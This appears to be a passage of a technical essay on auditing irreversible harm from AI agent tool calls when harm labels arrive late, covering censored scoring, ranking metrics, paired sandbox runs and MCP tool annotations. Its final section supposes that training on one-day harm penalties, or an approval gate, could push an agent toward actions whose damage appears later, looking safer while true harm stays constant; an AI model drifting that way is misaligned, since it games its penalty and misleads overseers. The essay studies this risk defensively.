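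*The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) analyses this problem. Administrative censoring means that the cut-off is known for every record, including those where the event came first. Kaplan–Meier weights are valid only if every record has the same chance of being cut off, so they are wrong if that chance depends on the tool. Estimating the weights from the inputs can be even worse. A flexible model estimates each record's chance of still being under observation as either 0 or 1, and the weighted score becomes a plain average that leaves out the unfinished records.

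Their solution at horizon H is to score only the records whose planned cut-off is H or later, and to weight them equally. The auditor leaves out every other record, even if it shows harm. In the example with 5,000 runs, the auditor scores the 2,500 long runs, with their 158 harms, and ignores the 8 harms in the one-day runs. To do this, the auditor must know when observation would have ended if no harm had appeared. The six fields proposed earlier don't include the planned cut-off, so the tester should add it.

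Kvamme and Borgan tested both scores on predictions of which customers would cancel the music service KKBox. They compared a model that used the period-by-period hazard method with yes/no classifiers trained without the unfinished records, which makes cancellations look too common. The classifiers scored better at long horizons with Kaplan–Meier weights, but the hazard method scored better on the administrative score. The true cancellation risks are unknown for KKBox, but in simulations with known risks, classifiers with access to the cut-off times also got better weighted scores than the true risks did. The problem largely disappeared when the cut-offs were hard to work out from the inputs.

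The administrative score needs planned cut-offs, so it can't handle sandbox crashes by itself. It also gives no information about the week-old tool at day 30, and the auditor should report this gap in the evidence.

### Why ranking scores are not enough

Many studies report only how well a model ranks cases. The C-index measures this as the share of comparable pairs in which the case with the higher predicted risk has the event first. Halving every predicted risk doesn't change the order, so it doesn't change the C-index. But at a gate that requires approval above 2%, an action with a true risk of 3% would then be scored at 1.5% and go through without approval.

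Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 92 papers on survival analysis and judged that about 72% either used measures that didn't fit their stated aim or gave no support for their assumptions about censoring. They also ran simulations that varied only how censoring arose. When censoring was strongly linked to the event, the model's true C-index fell slightly, from 0.634 to 0.609, while its true Brier score, averaged over time, rose from 0.090 to 0.245. The Brier scores varied a lot between repetitions, but a researcher who checked only the C-index, which measures ranking, would have missed most of the decline in performance.

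In the Apache projects, early labels changed the AUC, another ranking measure, by a median of 5%, compared with more than 50% for precision and recall. The difference is partly due to scale, since even random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5. Still, an auditor who saw only the AUC would have thought the labels were nearly accurate.

Lillelund and colleagues reject the defence that biased scores still allow fair comparisons because the bias affects every model equally. They argue that models with different assumptions about censoring need not suffer the same bias. The auditor cares about comparing an ordinary model with a corrected one, and these two differ in those assumptions.

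*The C-index illusion* (2026) supports this criticism only in part. It applied five tests to three published models from outside medicine, and only some of the tests found a fault. For example, prediction errors were larger at later horizons, but not relative to a simple benchmark. The paper concludes that the C-index missed some things that matter for decisions in these cases, but it doesn't reject the measure altogether. A ranking score is also the right choice when a reviewer can check only 50 actions a day and wants the riskiest ones.

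### Warning signs in ordinary records

Developers who don't have a test set of actions followed for a long time can look for three patterns in their everyday records. Each pattern suggests that the observation window is too short, though it can also have another cause.

| Warning sign | Other possible cause | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Newer actions look safer | A safeguard really works | Compare old and new actions at the same age |
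| "Safe" labels turn into "unsafe" after release | Somebody added a better detector | Check whether the harm appeared before or after the original window closed |
| Harms are still arriving when the window closes | Unrelated faults arrive at a steady rate | Run the same test without the action |

To check the first sign, the auditor can compare the rates of harm within seven days for last month's actions and last week's. If the rates match, the apparent improvement came from censoring. If last week's rate is lower, something has probably changed.

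The number of labels that change after release is informative only if somebody is looking for errors. Of the 4,984 "safe" labels on retention changes from the one-day test, about 300 should turn out to be wrong by day 30. If none do, the estimates of π and F may be too high, or the errors may have gone unnoticed because nobody asked for an old backup.

For the third sign, the auditor can compare the start of the window with the end. Among 500 retention changes watched for 30 days, about 14 cause harm in the first ten days and about 7 in the last ten. Harm is still occurring at half its initial rate when the window closes, so the process is clearly unfinished. In a 90-day window, about one change causes harm in the last ten days. When harm is rare, these counts are small, so seeing little or no harm at the end of the window is weak evidence that the process has finished.

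### Harm that no check can find

If the checks find only a share s of all harms, the survival curve levels off at 1 − sπ instead of 1 − π, however long the test lasts. The curve may look complete even when s is far below 100%.

An auditor can estimate s, the share of harm that the checks find, by damaging 50 copies of the sandbox in known ways, such as removing a backup or altering a figure in a report, and then running the ordinary checks. If the checks find the damage in 40 copies, s is about 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 67% to 89%. An observed harm rate of 8% would then suggest a true rate of about 10%. The estimate covers only the kinds of damage the auditor thought to plant, which may be easier to find than other kinds.

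Training data can hide the gap. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model to stop an agent before it does something hazardous. The steps leading up to a recorded hazard get a training target above 0, so the model learns to warn in advance, but every step in a run with no recorded hazard gets a target of 0. Lin and colleagues report that the guard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. That figure depends on somebody having identified the hazard, so it can't measure how well the guard would do on damage that nobody recorded or that came after the run ended.

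### Harm that depends on other people

Some harms occur only through customers or colleagues, who don't exist in a sandbox. Suppose 40% of the harm from retention changes depends on such people. The sandbox then shows an eventual-harm probability of 6% instead of 10%, and its curve levels off at 94%. The curve looks normal, and a formal test would correctly show that the follow-up was long enough for the harms the sandbox can produce.

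Scripts that imitate customers and colleagues can recover part of the missing 40%. To measure the rest, the developer has to follow a random sample of actions in real use. For retention changes, the developer can do this without losing anyone's data by keeping an extra backup for 120 days and telling neither the users nor the agent. When somebody asks for an old document that the normal backups no longer hold, the developer records the harm that would have occurred and restores the document from the extra backup.

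Among 500 real retention changes, about 47 would show such a harm by day 90, compared with about 28 in the sandbox. The auditor could then scale up the sandbox results for similar tools. An extra backup doesn't help with effects that leave the company, such as an email to the wrong person. For those, the developer can only study incidents that happen anyway or have a person judge the likely damage.

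### Faults the action did not cause

A longer observation window gives a tester more chances to blame an action for damage it didn't cause, such as a failed disk, an expired certificate or a crash in another program. If unrelated faults that look like irreversible harm occur at a rate of 0.1% a day, they will affect about 7% of harmless actions over 72 days.

Of the 5,000 retention changes, 4,500 are harmless, and the tester wrongly labels about 313 of these "unsafe". About 455 of the 500 harmful changes show their own damage by then, so roughly two fifths of the "unsafe" labels are wrong. In a one-day test, about one fifth would be wrong. The share grows with time because new cases of real harm become less frequent while unrelated faults keep occurring without slowing down. These faults also keep the survival curve from levelling off, so the follow-up never looks long enough.

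Paired runs can correct for this. The tester starts two copies of the sandbox from the same state, runs the action in one of them, and treats both identically afterwards. By day 72, 15.4% of the copies with the action show damage and 6.9% of the copies without it do. Subtracting gives 8.5%, which is slightly too low because an unrelated fault sometimes strikes a run that the action would have damaged anyway. If the two causes are independent, dividing the undamaged shares gives the right answer:

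1 − 84.6% / 93.1% = 9.1%

Pairs are better at correcting the harm rate than at correcting individual labels. If an outage damages both copies on the same day, the action probably wasn't responsible. But if a disk fails in only one copy, the result looks the same as if the action had caused the damage. The tester then has to trace the cause or repeat the run.

The extra runs needn't double the amount of computation, because one copy without the action can serve as the comparison for several actions that start from the same state. However, a fault in that copy affects all of those comparisons.

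### Tools that change while the labels mature

A test set that took 90 days to mature describes the tools and the agent of 90 days ago. If the provider has since halved its backup period, a correction can pass the backtest but fail on today's actions. The auditor should record the version of each tool and model, separate results from before and after a major change, and repeat a small fixed set of tests every month. If the same actions start causing harm sooner or more often, the old estimate of F no longer applies.

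A change in the overall harm rate may mean that the tools have become more dangerous or that the agent is using the dangerous ones more often. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) separates these causes by monitoring recall, the share of harmful cases a model catches, and specificity, the share of harmless cases it lets through.

Suppose a gate stops 80% of harmful calls (its recall) and lets 90% of harmless ones through (its specificity). If 10% of calls are harmful, 47% of its warnings are right. If the agent's behavior changes and only 5% are harmful, that figure falls to 30%, although recall and specificity stay the same. In tests on synthetic data and four real data sets, a detector based on these two measures gave no extra false alarms when only the class proportions changed, unlike detectors based on the error rate.

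This separation works only if the mix of harmful calls stays similar. If overwrites become rarer and retention changes more common, recall can fall even when the tools and the gate stay the same, because the gate is worse at detecting slow harm than fast harm.

Late labels complicate the monitoring too. Until a label arrives, Prati and de Faria count the case as partly harmful, in proportion to the model's predicted probability of harm, so any error in those probabilities carries over into the result. The method recovered recall on some of the real data, but only partly corrected precision and specificity. An auditor can use it as an early warning, but it can't replace the long-followed test set because it assumes the model is well calibrated.

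### Can declared rules replace outcome tests?

Some actions don't need to be watched, because a tool's builders know what it does and can declare whether its effects are reversible. A declared rule works from the first day, takes almost no effort, and isn't subject to censoring. For example, builders can label sending an email as irreversible without a 72-day test.

In practice, few tools have useful declarations. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted these marks on 98,291 tools from the official registry in July 2026. The field for destructive effects was filled in for 65.8% of the tools, but it applies only to tools that aren't read-only. As a result, 12.9% had a usable answer, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation.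 *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found any such annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

Neither figure shows how many declarations are true, because the census didn't involve calling the tools. A tool may have protections that its developer didn't declare. But there are also reasons to doubt the declarations. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) studies tools whose descriptions don't match their code, and urges developers to disclose side effects such as changes to data and transfers to outside services.

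Automatic labelling doesn't fill the gap yet. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two people examined the tools in 40 randomly chosen software repositories and identified 319 as destructive. The study's automatic method had flagged only 54 of these, partly because it failed to find 131 of the tools. In a separate check of 60 tools, human annotators rejected the study's "destructive" label for five because they judged the actions reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The study estimates that excluding such actions would remove about 12% of the destructive tools, so a "destructive" label doesn't always mean that the effects are irreversible.

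Better declarations would help, and the detailed Reversibility Classes are an attempt at them, but a rule can still be wrong about a particular situation. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, Git's documented undo command removed another contributor's work. A rule also can't show how often harm follows. It can state that shortening a retention period may destroy backups, but not that only 10% of such changes lead to a loss anyone cares about, so a gate based on the rule alone would stop all of them.

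Rules should supply the first label, and outcome tests should check the rules. If a provider promises to keep backups for 30 days, a tester can try a restore on day 29 and another on day 31. One failed restore on day 29 would cast doubt on every label that relies on the same promise, so a few well-chosen tests can correct many labels.

### Could training favour late harm?

So far the agent's behaviour has been independent of the labels. That may change if a developer also uses the labels to train the agent by penalising it whenever an action causes irreversible harm. With a 24-hour window, the agent receives no penalty for harm that occurs on day 2.

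Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and can either overwrite old files or shorten the backup-retention period. Both have a 10% chance of destroying something that matters. The agent is penalized for 10% of overwrites but only 0.33% of retention changes, so training pushes it towards the retention change. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone or knowing about the window.

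The agent would appear safer in the records. If it starts with equal numbers of each action and ends up choosing the retention change 90% of the time, the harm observed within a day falls from 5.2% to 1.3%, while the true rate stays at 10%. An approval gate trained on one-day labels could have a similar effect without training the agent, if the agent switches to retention changes whenever the gate blocks an overwrite.

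No published experiment seems to have tested this argument on agents. The effect might be weak, because many tasks can't be done in two ways that differ only in when the harm occurs. A language model has also already learned a lot about backups before this training starts, and penalties for quick harm might make it less likely to destroy data in general.

A developer could test this argument by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks in a sandbox with a movable clock, penalizing one copy for harm that occurs within a day of an action and the other for harm within 90 days. The developer would then follow both copies' actions to day 90. If the argument is right, the copy trained with the one-day penalty should cause less harm than the other on the first day but more afterwards.

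Until somebody runs such a test, it is safer to base penalties on the corrected probability of harm by H than on the harm seen in the window. The retention change and the overwrite then receive nearly the same penalty if H is long enough. Errors in the correction would still matter, because training would favour actions whose risk the correction underestimates. The long-followed test set should therefore stay out of the agent's training as well as the gate's, and the auditor should keep adding recent actions to it, since training may have changed which actions the agent takes.
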